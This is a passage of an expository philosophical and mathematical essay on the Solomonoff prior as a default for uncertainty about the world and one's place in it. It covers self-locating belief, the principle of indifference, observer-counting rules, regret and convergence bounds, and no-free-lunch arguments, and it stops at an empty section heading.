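# The Solomonoff Prior as a Default for Uncertainty about the World and One's Place in It

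## Not knowing which world one is in, or where in it

The Solomonoff prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher on inductive inference, published the idea in 1964, and some philosophers and computer scientists have since recommended it as a default starting point for reasoners who have very little to go on. Reasoners are in that position when they ask how the world as a whole is built or, more strangely, which of its observers they are.

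The background is Bayesian epistemology, which studies how confident people should be in various propositions and how evidence should change that confidence. Bayesians write a degree of confidence, or credence, as a number between 0 and 1. The prior is the set of credences a reasoner holds before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the set they hold afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry on a site of mathematical explanations, gives the rule in odds form:

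P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose someone thinks a coin is ten times more likely to be fair than two-headed, then sees four heads in a row. The probability of that is 1 for a two-headed coin and 1/16 for a fair one, so the odds, which were 10 to 1 in favor of a fair coin, are now 16 to 10 against it. After a few more tosses, the starting odds would hardly matter.

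If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. In *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) gives the example of intelligent life evolving on Earth. On one hypothesis, intelligent life arises easily on Earth-like planets, and on another it almost never does. As long as the universe is large enough for it to arise somewhere on either hypothesis, anyone who asks whether intelligent life arose on their own planet will find that it did. Bostrom concludes that the observation does not favor either hypothesis. Telepathic contact with every other intelligent species would not help, since all of them would report the same thing.

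When there is little evidence, or when the competing hypotheses predict it equally well, the prior determines the answer, and Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Some priors that obey all the axioms of probability make that person more confident that the next raven will be black, while others leave their confidence unchanged or even lower it.

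Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is internally coherent, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias. Subjectivists often defend their view with theorems showing that, under certain conditions, people with different priors can expect to converge as their shared evidence grows. This helps somewhat in the coin case, but not when the likelihood ratio is 1, because two people who start at odds of 10 to 1 and 1 to 10 will stay there however long they look.

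### Two kinds of ignorance

The philosopher David Lewis described two gods who know every fact about the world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), the case is meant to show that someone could know everything about what the world is like and still not know their own position in it. In a more ordinary example from John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five.

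To handle such ignorance, Lewis replaced possible worlds with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and a marked time, which one can write as a triple (world, time, individual). Both gods inhabit one world, but there are two centred worlds that each of them might occupy. Credences over centred worlds split into two factors:

P(world and position) = P(world) × P(position | world)

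A reasoner needs both factors. The first is a prior over ways the world might be, and the second is a prior over places in the world, given which world it is.

*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius 2016) gives a simple case against trying to avoid the second factor by ignoring facts about oneself and reasoning only from facts about the world. Twenty-one friends have booked all twenty-one rooms of a hotel. One of them remembers reading about the rooms' colours, but not whether all but one are red or only one is, and thinks the two equally likely. The friends pick rooms at random, and this guest's room is red. "Someone is in a red room" was certain on either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 1. "I am in a red room" has probability 20/21 on the first hypothesis and 1/21 on the second, a ratio of 20, and it seems plain that the guest should now favour the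 mostly red hotel by 20 to 1.

In the hotel, the figure of 1/21 per room comes from the random choice of rooms. As Bostrom remarks, there is no evidence that a comparable mechanism assigned people to their places in the universe. Observation often cannot tell people where they are either. Bostrom imagines a world that consists of a prison with a hundred cells and one inmate in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and the inmates know this but cannot see the outside of their own cells. If the interiors match, "I am in cell 7" and "I am in cell 93" predict the same view, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however closely the inmate inspects the walls. Questions about one's position are therefore often extreme cases of thin evidence, because observers in different places can see the same things.

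Most people say that an inmate should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. Bostrom supports this by arguing that if all the inmates must share one credence, an outsider could devise bets that guarantee them a collective loss unless that credence is 90%. The answer is hard to dispute, but it depends on giving each cell the same weight.

### The principle of indifference

Equal weighting is the traditional default. John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference, though he criticized it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* takes from him the formulation that alternatives are equally probable relative to what one knows if one knows no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives 1/6 for each face of a symmetrical die and 1/100 for each cell in the prison. It works well when there are finitely many alternatives and one obvious way to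 list them.

There are often several ways to list the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, indifference over side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a given cube has a side of at most half a foot. Those are also the cubes with a face area of at most a quarter of a square foot, and indifference over area gives 1/4. Indifference over volume gives 1/8.

The same trouble arises with discrete quantities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of drawing a ball a thousand times, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. One reasoner is indifferent over the number of black balls drawn, and so gives each total from 0 to 1000 a probability of 1/1001. Another is indifferent over the possible sequences of colours. Far more sequences contain about 500 black balls than contain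 nearly all black or nearly none, so this reasoner gives exactly 500 a probability of about 2.5%, and a thousand black balls a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹.

They also differ in what they can learn. After 999 black balls in a row, the first reasoner expects another black ball with probability 1000/1001. The second still gives it probability 1/2, because the sequences "999 black, then black" and "999 black, then white" have equal weight. Dorr and Arntzenius think that where anyone can make sense of a uniform prior at all, it usually prevents learning about the world from any finite amount of evidence.

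Roger White defends the principle of indifference by arguing that the fault lies with the judgements people feed into it. The evidence, he says, cannot really be symmetrical over both lengths and areas, so at least one of those judgements is mistaken. That may well be right, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone still has to say how to recognise a genuine symmetry. Another defender, the physicist E. T. Jaynes, looked for an assignment of probabilities that stays the same when one restates the problem in an equivalent form, for instance in different units. For a square with a side between 1 and 4 centimetres, indifference over length gives a probability of 1/3 that the side is under 2 centimetres, indifference over area gives 1/5, and Jaynes's method gives 1/2. His answer is attractive for squares, where there is a physical symmetry to appeal to, but it is much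 less clear what the corresponding symmetry would be among whole theories of the universe.

A second failure arises when there are infinitely many places where one might be, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On the standard axioms, no uniform distribution over them exists, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If each place had probability one in a million, the first two million would already add up to 2, and any other positive number overshoots in the same way. If each had probability zero, the total would be zero. Giving up countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many separate alternatives add up in the ordinary way, makes a uniform distribution possible. But each place still gets probability zero, and uniformity doesn't determine the probabilities of many infinite collections of places.

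This matters in cosmology. In the picture that Dorr and Arntzenius attribute to the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, a fixed stock of particles interacts forever, and every possible observation occurs infinitely many times. Saying that most observers see one thing and few see another would then require comparing infinite sets of the same size. One could count observers within longer and longer stretches of time and take the limit of their proportions. Dorr and Arntzenius ask what would make that the right way to count, and how to extend it to a universe infinite in space as well.

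### Rules for counting observers

Philosophers have mostly set infinity aside and looked for rules about finite populations. Bostrom formulated the two best-known ones. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each observer reasons as if they were a random member of a chosen class of actual observers, called the reference class. Philosophers disagree about which observers belong in it. Because some observers live longer than others, Bostrom also considers applying the rule to observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's experience, all equally long. He holds that their exact length doesn't matter so long as it is short compared with the observer's whole existence, so one can take an observer-moment to be too short to contain a noticeable change. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one weights worlds in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they contain.

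In one of Bostrom's examples, a fair coin toss determines how many men are created. If it lands tails, there is one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, there are two, one with a black beard and one with a red beard. A man who knows all this finds that his beard is black. Under SSA, the probability of having a black beard is 1 on tails and 1/2 on heads, so his credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If SIA applies as well, his credence in heads starts at 2/3, because heads creates twice as many observers, and seeing his black beard lowers it to 1/2.

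SSA's answer also depends on the reference class. Bostrom thinks that if heads had produced a stone instead of the second man, SSA would leave the probability of heads at 1/2, since nobody could have turned out to be a stone. It is harder to say whether chimpanzees and Neanderthals belong in the class.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows that combining the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the choice of reference class irrelevant, as long as the class includes everyone with one's own evidence. Suppose that if a hypothesis A is true, the reference class contains C observers, D of whom have exactly one's own evidence. SSA alone gives A a weight proportional to P(A) × D/C, which depends on the choice of class. SIA multiplies this by C, leaving P(A) × D.

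That is an advantage, but SIA also has awkward consequences. Dorr and Arntzenius object that a bias towards large populations would make people confident, before looking, that intelligent life evolves easily. Two thought experiments, Sleeping Beauty and the Presumptuous Philosopher, lead to opposite conclusions about whether to accept SIA. Neal rejects both assumptions as ad hoc and proposes that people condition only on the fact that someone with their exact memories exists.

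SSA and SIA specify how to count observers within a world and how the count should adjust that world's weight, but neither specifies its initial weight, P(A). Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver encountered this problem when they put a uniform prior on how many humans will ever live, because the expected total depended on where they cut off the list of possible totals. Bostrom replied that the prior has to come from an ordinary assessment of wars, asteroids and other dangers. That seems reasonable for the future of humanity, where there are dangers to assess, but it doesn't help us choose between two cosmologies that predict the same observations.

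Dorr and Arntzenius acknowledge the same gap. Their principle is close to SSA. It says that, given a hypothesis about the world, the probability of being an observer of some kind equals the expected share of all observer-time belonging to such observers. It yields a prior over positions only when combined with a prior over worlds, and only where the total observer-time is finite. For the prior over worlds they appeal to simplicity, but they think it would be foolish at present to reduce simplicity to precise axioms.

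Rathmanner and Hutter would replace indifference with Solomonoff's weighting, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. Because these weights are unequal, they can have a finite total even over an infinite list of hypotheses. A position in a world also has a description, so weighting by description length might supply both the prior over worlds and the prior over positions.

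## How the Solomonoff prior is built

To weight hypotheses by the length of their descriptions, one has to choose a language for the descriptions. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, chose the programs of a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on endless tapes by following a finite table of rules. A universal one can imitate any other Turing machine if its program starts with a description of that machine.

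Solomonoff's first idea, in a 1960 technical report, was to give a sequence probability 2^(−n) if its shortest description has n binary digits. As Gács and Vitányi recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011), these probabilities add up to infinity, because the 2^n strings of n digits have a total weight of 1 and there are infinitely many lengths. The idea also allows only powers of two as probabilities.

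Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, devised the version now in use, which avoids both difficulties. It appears in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (Zvonkin and Levin 1970) and in Levin's 1971 dissertation, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin 2010).

### A computer fed with coin tosses

The machine has three tapes, as described in Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003). The input tape holds the program, which the machine reads bit by bit in one direction. The work tape is memory, and the machine can move back and forth on it and overwrite its contents. The machine can only add bits to the end of the output tape. Computer scientists call such a machine monotone because it never erases or changes bits it has already written there. The output represents the data, which one can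 think of as an observer's experience in binary code.

One universal machine of this kind is chosen as the reference machine, and a fair coin toss determines each bit on its input tape. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

Gács and Vitányi remark that the Solomonoff prior keeps the principle of indifference but applies it to programs. All programs of the same length have the same probability, but their outputs do not. A short program can print a thousand black balls, whereas most sequences of a thousand black and white balls have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. Fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^1000 sequences. Indifference over programs therefore allows learning from past observations, which indifference over sequences prevented.

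To calculate M(x), one adds up the probabilities of the programs that produce it. A program p with |p| bits has probability 2^(−|p|) of turning up at the start of the tape. But if p produces x, then so does p followed by a 0 or a 1, and adding all three would count the same coin tosses twice. Solomonoff therefore counts only minimal programs, whose output would no longer begin with x if one dropped their last bit:

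M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

No minimal program for x is the beginning of another. For any set of strings with this property, the weights 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. This is because 2^(−|p|) is the probability that an infinite series of fair coin tosses begins with p, and the series can begin with at most one string from the set. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. The weights of 0, 1 and 00 add up to 5/4, but the inequality doesn't apply to this set because 0 is the beginning of 00.

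The same property has to hold within a program. A typical program describes another machine and then gives that machine's input, so the reference machine has to detect where the description ends using only 0s and 1s. Levin's method is to double every digit and add 01 at the end, so that 101 becomes 11001101. The machine reads the digits in pairs and stops at the first pair that don't match. Codes that mark their own end like this are called self-delimiting. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses a shorter code that gives the length of the description first. For a description of 1,000 bits, this adds about twenty bits instead of a thousand.

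### The same prior as a mixture of predictors

There is an equivalent form that looks more like ordinary Bayesian reasoning. List all the monotone machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and let cᵢ be the self-delimiting description of Tᵢ. The random input begins with cᵢ with probability 2^(−|cᵢ|), and from then on the reference machine behaves like Tᵢ fed with random bits. If νᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, fed in this way, produces an output beginning with x, then, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*,

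M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), with weights wᵢ = 2^(−|cᵢ|)

Each νᵢ is a hypothesis about where the data come from. A machine that ignores its random input and prints a fixed sequence corresponds to a deterministic hypothesis. A machine that copies its input corresponds to the hypothesis that the data are tosses of a fair coin. More elaborate machines turn the random bits into other distributions. Every computable probability distribution over sequences appears on the list. With Levin's doubling code, the weight of the i-th machine falls roughly as 1/i², fast enough that the weights have a finite sum.

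The two forms describe the same class of priors. According to the representation theorem in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), feeding random bits to a universal monotone machine always gives a mixture with computable weights over the hypotheses on such a list, and every such mixture comes from some universal machine.

However, the mixture does not determine a unique set of credences in the hypotheses. In an example from Lang, ν is an equal blend of ν₀ and ν₁. A reasoner who gives 1/3 to each of the three makes the same predictions as one who gives 1/2 to ν₀, 1/2 to ν₁ and nothing to ν. M determines the probability of every string of data, but credences in the theories behind the data also depend on how M is divided among them.

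M also differs from an ordinary probability distribution, in which the probabilities of x0 and x1 (the string x followed by a 0 or a 1) add up to the probability of x. Under M they can add up to less, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. Those programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Mathematicians call a function that can lose probability in this way a semimeasure.

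No algorithm can list exactly the machines that never stall, although admitting only those would be neater. Zvonkin and Levin point out that no computable distribution is universal among all computable distributions. Levin therefore widened the class to all monotone machines, which an algorithm can list. M then belongs to the class it mixes. M is still incomputable, but one can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x.

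Solomonoff disliked the missing probability and preferred to rescale the probabilities of the two continuations at every step so that none was lost. Others interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence, or the universe, ends. Sterkenburg's reading seems safer. He regards the missing probability as mainly a formal necessity, and asks why one would not encode such an ending in the data like any other event.

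### Predicting the next bit

After the data x, the probability that the next bit is b is the conditional probability M(xb)/M(x). In the mixture form, the wᵢ are the prior, and Bayes' rule multiplies each wᵢ by νᵢ(x). The prediction is then the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights. If the leak makes the probabilities of 0 and 1 total less than 1, one can rescale them.

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to see how it works. Suppose that the data are 0000 and that only these programs remain:

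| Program | Length | Probability it gave to 0000 | Weight after 0000 | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints zeros for ever | 4 bits | 1 | 2⁻⁴ = 64/1024 | 1 |
| Prints four zeros, then ones | 10 bits | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1024 | 0 |
| Copies random bits | 6 bits | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁶ × 2⁻⁴ = 1/1024 | 1/2 |

The total weight is 66/1024. Of those 66 parts, the zeros program contributes 64 to the prediction that the next bit is 0, the switching program contributes none, and the copying program contributes half a part. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 64.5/66, or about 0.977.

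The switching program and the copying program end up with equal weights. The copying program is four bits shorter, but it assigns the data a probability of only 1 in 16, which lowers its weight as much as four more bits of length would. This is because the reference machine can print 0000 by copying only if its input contains the six-bit program followed by 0000, which is ten bits in all.

If the next bit is 1, the zeros program is ruled out. The switching program predicted the 1 with certainty and the copying program gave it probability 1/2, so the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of the switching program, and the probability of another 1 is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. Four zeros were weak evidence, so a single 1 was enough to overturn a prediction that had looked secure.

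If the zeros continue instead, the chance of a 1 in this small example roughly halves with every bit. In the full prior, it falls much more slowly. For every n, there is a program that prints n zeros and then a 1. Stating n takes about log₂ n bits, so the program has a weight of around 1/n. Levin shows that the probability of a 1 after n zeros is typically 1/n, to within a factor that grows like the square of log n. The reasoner who was indifferent over the number of black balls gave a similar answer.

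Levin warns that after 10,000 years of daily sunrises, the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow would be about 1 in 3,650,000 only if those sunrises were all anyone knew about the sun.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce it. Solomonoff discovered it first, as a by-product of his work on induction, and Kolmogorov found it independently while studying information and randomness. A variant, Km(x), is convenient for comparison with M and is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x.

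One half of the relation to the prior is immediate. The shortest program is one of the terms in the sum for M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^(−Km(x)). The other half takes more work, and Gács and Vitányi state the two together. Up to an additive constant on the left,

Km(x) − 2 log₂ Km(x) ≤ −log₂ M(x) ≤ Km(x)

In the three-program example, Km(0000) is 4 and −log₂ M(0000) is about 3.96 because M also counts the two longer programs. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, the two quantities could differ by about forty bits. Predicting from the shortest program alone is therefore often similar to predicting from the whole sum, but the sum is larger for data that many programs produce, and its ratios can take values other than powers of two.

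### Dominance and the regret bound

Zvonkin and Levin prove that the prior is never smaller than a fixed fraction of any rival on the list. This property is called dominance, and in the mixture form the proof takes one line. M(x) is a sum of terms none of which is negative, and one of them is wᵢνᵢ(x), so for every string x

M(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

The fraction wᵢ depends on the rival but not on the data. Most of the mathematical case for the prior depends on this inequality, which leads directly to a guarantee about predictions.

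To state the guarantee one needs a way of scoring predictors. Log loss scores each prediction by −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. A predictor that gave it probability 1 loses nothing, one that gave it 1/2 loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/8 loses three. Probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total loss of M on the data x is −log₂ M(x). The regret of M against the rival νᵢ is the difference between their total losses:

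−log₂ M(x) − (−log₂ νᵢ(x)) = log₂ (νᵢ(x)/M(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/wᵢ) = |cᵢ|

The inequality is dominance with the terms rearranged. If another predictor can be described in 100 bits, M's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits, even after a billion observations. In the three-program example, M loses at most four bits on an endless run of zeros, and it loses 3.96 bits on the first four zeros.

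The bound on M's regret holds for any data, even if an adversary chooses every bit, but how useful it is depends on the number of observations. A forecaster who gives every bit probability 1/2 loses exactly n bits on n observations, so its regret against any rival is at most n. M's guarantee is stronger than this only once n exceeds the length of the rival's description in bits.

### Convergence

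A further theorem, which Solomonoff published in 1978, does make an assumption about the source. Suppose that a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, one that never stalls, and that μ has weight w in the mixture. At each step, take the probability that M gives to the next bit being 1, subtract the true probability according to μ, and square the difference. The expected total of these squared errors, over an infinite future, satisfies

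expected total ≤ ½ ln (1/w)

The proof uses the regret bound. The squared error at each step is at most half the expected extra log loss at that step, measured with natural logarithms. Over all steps, these extra losses add up to the expected regret against μ, which is at most ln (1/w). Solomonoff states the result for the rescaled version of the prior, where the bound is tighter, and credits Gács with the proof for M itself.

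For a source with a 100-bit description, the total expected squared error is at most about 35, so the expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. Because the total is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. M eventually predicts the digits of π with near certainty and assigns a probability close to 1/2 to each value of the random bits.

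The theorem limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur. For example, a source that prints a million zeros and then switches to ones has a short description, because a million is easy to specify, but M will still be badly wrong at the switch. The convergence also applies only to predictions, so it does not help anyone choose between hypotheses that predict the same data.

### Changing the machine

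Everything so far depends on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Kolmogorov proved independently, limits how much the choice can matter. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, which depends on the machines but not on x, such that for every string x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Here K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities measured on the two machines. A program for V can run on U with an interpreter for V in front of it, which adds the same number of bits to every program. Programs for U can run on V in the same way. The argument also applies to the prior, so M_U(x) and M_V(x) are always within a factor of 2^c of each other.

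If c is 1,000 bits and x is a million bits long, the two complexities differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol. If x is only 100 bits long, the theorem allows it to be trivially simple relative to one machine and patternless relative to the other. Sterkenburg stresses that the order of the choices matters. If the two machines are fixed first, the difference per symbol vanishes as the data grow, but once a string is fixed, one can still find two machines for which its complexities differ by any amount.

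M_U and M_V can make different predictions even though the ratio between them is bounded. If a computable source generates the data, the predictions of both converge with probability 1 to the source's probabilities, and therefore to each other. Without that assumption, as Sterkenburg notes, any two such priors have some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

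## Arguments for using it as the default

These theorems show what happens to a reasoner who starts from a Solomonoff prior, but not why anyone should start there. Advocates of the prior have given several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Leaving nothing out

Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. The Solomonoff prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, which Rathmanner and Hutter think covers essentially any environment that science deals with. It therefore satisfies a principle they take from Epicurus, that one should keep every theory that is consistent with the observations. If somebody invents a theory only after seeing the data, Bayes' rule doesn't supply its starting credence, but the Solomonoff prior has already assigned one based on the length of the theory's description.

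The restriction to computable hypotheses is an assumption about nature. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, the computability restrictions on statisticians don't apply to nature. Even someone who accepts the assumption has no reason yet to prefer the Solomonoff prior to many others. Convergence also holds for any mixture that gives every computable distribution a positive weight, even one that puts half its total weight on a single elaborate conspiracy theory.

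### Equal weight for every input

Rathmanner and Hutter also try to derive the weights from neutrality. Suppose an unknown program of at most ten bits generates the data. Neutrality then means giving each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings the same probability. A four-bit program forms the start of 64 of these strings, because any six bits can follow it without changing what it does. It therefore gets a probability of 64/1024, or 1/16, while a program that needs all ten bits gets 1/1024. Raising the limit above ten bits leaves the 1/16 unchanged, and removing the limit gives the Solomonoff prior. They see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations.

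Sterkenburg's representation theorem, which connects random inputs with mixtures of hypotheses, makes the neutrality look less impressive. The input bits can come from a fair coin or from any other computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The universal machines suited to that distribution generate exactly the same class of priors as fair tosses do. If a coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, for example, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, and a program of three 0s has a probability of 0.001. The same prior can come from equal weights on one machine and from these very unequal weights on another. Sterkenburg concludes that the link with indifference, like the link with short descriptions, depends on how one chooses to write the prior down.

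A defender could reply that fair coin tosses are the natural choice once the machine has been chosen. Commenters on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about this. One held that fair tosses are the most natural model of an input we know nothing about. Another answered that nobody gets programs by picking bits at random, and that modern compilers usually reject a program with junk added at the end. On that view, the padding that favours short programs is an artefact of the machine's design.

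A prior that is neutral over inputs is still partial about other things. One commenter complained that a program can run normally for a long time and then change its output, and that this takes very few extra bits if the moment of change is easy to specify. If a catastrophe's date takes ten extra bits to state, the hypothesis that includes the catastrophe gets 1/1024 of the weight of the same hypothesis without it. One might have expected the probability of catastrophe to vary smoothly over time, but the reasoner would consider it far more likely on certain dates than on neighbouring ones, because those dates are easier to specify on the machine. The cube factory example has a similar problem, since indifference over lengths was not indifference over areas.

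### Why long programs must get little weight

Another argument doesn't rely on coin tosses. There are infinitely many programs, and their probabilities can add up to at most 1, so sufficiently long programs must each get very little. The following short proof uses Ben Weinstein-Raun's formulation. Take any positive probability e, such as 1/1000. At most 1/e programs, here a thousand, can have probability e or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Let L be the length of the longest of these programs. Every program longer than L then has a probability below e.

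Anyone whose probabilities sum to one must therefore favor shorter programs to some extent, but the preference is extremely weak. The length L beyond which probabilities must fall can be as large as one likes, and programs up to that length can be ranked in any order. One could make the first trillion programs steadily more probable as they get longer, and let the probabilities fall only after that.

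The order doesn't have to become sensible for longer programs either. In an example from the discussion of *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, one favoured program of each length n has a weight of 0.999ⁿ/10,000, so the favoured program of 1,000 bits has about as much weight as fair tosses would give to a program of fifteen bits. The proof would also work just as well with the number of 1s in a program instead of its length, and nobody thinks that programs with few 1s deserve special credence.

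Another commenter supposed that the universe is finite and that no program above a certain length could ever run in it. Equal weights on the remaining programs would then make a good prior, and so would weights that increase with length. Prediction would still work, in the sense that the true program is on the list and enough evidence will pick it out. The commenter concluded that the preference for short programs comes only from using an infinite list, and thought it absurd that a maxim for reasoning here and now should depend on whether the list is infinite. Someone else accepted that Occam's razor doesn't apply in a finite universe.

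The commenter seems right about eventual success, but "enough evidence" can mean a great deal of evidence. If a reasoner spreads equal weights over 2^1,000,000 different predictors, the regret bound is a million bits against each of them, including the one that prints only zeros. Weights that favour short programs give a far better guarantee against the short ones and a slightly worse one against most of the rest. That trade is worth making only if one has some reason to care more about the short ones.

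### A limit on the cost of being wrong

A more precise argument is that dominance limits the prior's regret against every alternative on the list. A reasoner who starts with poor assumptions therefore makes only a limited amount of extra error in total, however long they keep predicting. Rathmanner and Hutter add that any other reasonable prior gives roughly the same bounds or weaker ones.

Advocates often argue that this guarantee vindicates Occam's razor. Sterkenburg replies that the guarantee comes entirely from dominance and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. The proof requires every hypothesis to have a positive weight, but it does not use the fact that shorter hypotheses have larger weights. By his representation theorem, a prior that puts half its weight on a conspiracy theory is also a Solomonoff prior on some contrived machine, provided that the weights are computable.

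Sterkenburg also doubts that "simple" has a definite meaning. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which more probable strings have shorter codewords, so whatever a reasoner expects counts as simple in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, agree on this point. Sterkenburg thinks that without an independent standard of simplicity, the advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior has little more substance than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

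The prior's weights determine how tightly regret is capped relative to each rival predictor. They add up to at most 1, so a reasoner has to choose which rivals get a tight cap. Dominance gives no guidance on that choice, which largely determines the predictions when data are scarce.

The guarantee also depends on log loss, under which a predictor can limit its loss by keeping its probabilities near 1/2. Suppose the score is instead the number of wrong guesses, and the reasoner always guesses whichever bit M makes more probable. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that an adversary could supply the opposite bit every time. After 1,000 bits the reasoner would have made 1,000 mistakes, while at least one of the rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" would have made at most 500. They doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing it requires knowing M, which no algorithm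 can compute.

### No free lunch

According to a family of results known as no-free-lunch theorems, a reasoner with no preference among hypotheses learns nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that one can check by counting. Suppose that a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and that one has seen its outputs for m of them. Each of the n − m unseen inputs could still have any of the k outputs, so exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. For any unseen input, each of the k outputs occurs in k^(n−m−1) of those functions, so a reasoner who has no preference among the functions has no reason to expect one output over another.

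In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. One observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and each possible value of f(0) belongs to 19^15 of them. Most people would choose the first of the following two functions:

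f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The second fits just as well, because the added product is zero at all three observed points. The first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives 9.

Counting the functions in a family isn't enough to justify preferring a straight line to f₂. This arithmetic has 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less and only 361 of the form ax + b, so finding a straight line that fits three points is more impressive than finding such a cubic. But f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². Ebtekar and colleagues contrived that family, but its size doesn't show what is wrong with it. If f₂ is the true function, a reasoner who searches that family does better than one who fits straight lines.

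Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss the no-free-lunch theorems because the theorems treat all possible data as equally likely. They doubt that anyone who has seen only black ravens really thinks the next is just as likely to be white. They argue that the world is full of structure and that methods that exploit it perform well. People do reason this way, but the evidence that the world has structure is past experience, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies to that experience too.

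One can number all the possible functions and treat each solved problem as a single data point, the number of the correct function. Guessing the answer to the next problem is then the same task as guessing f(0), with problems in place of inputs. However many problems one has solved, the next answer could be any of the 19^19 functions, and each comes next in equally many of the possible continuations. A thousand problems in which the obvious function was correct are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the obvious function will be correct next time.

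Evolution can't produce the missing bias from nothing either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute some function on the 19 points. Each day they get one input, and only the creatures that return that same number survive. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only 1/19 of the survivors will get through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance.

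A learner therefore needs some bias that it did not learn. This is a good reply to the objection that the Solomonoff prior is biased, but it equally supports a prior that favors f₂.

### The information vantage point

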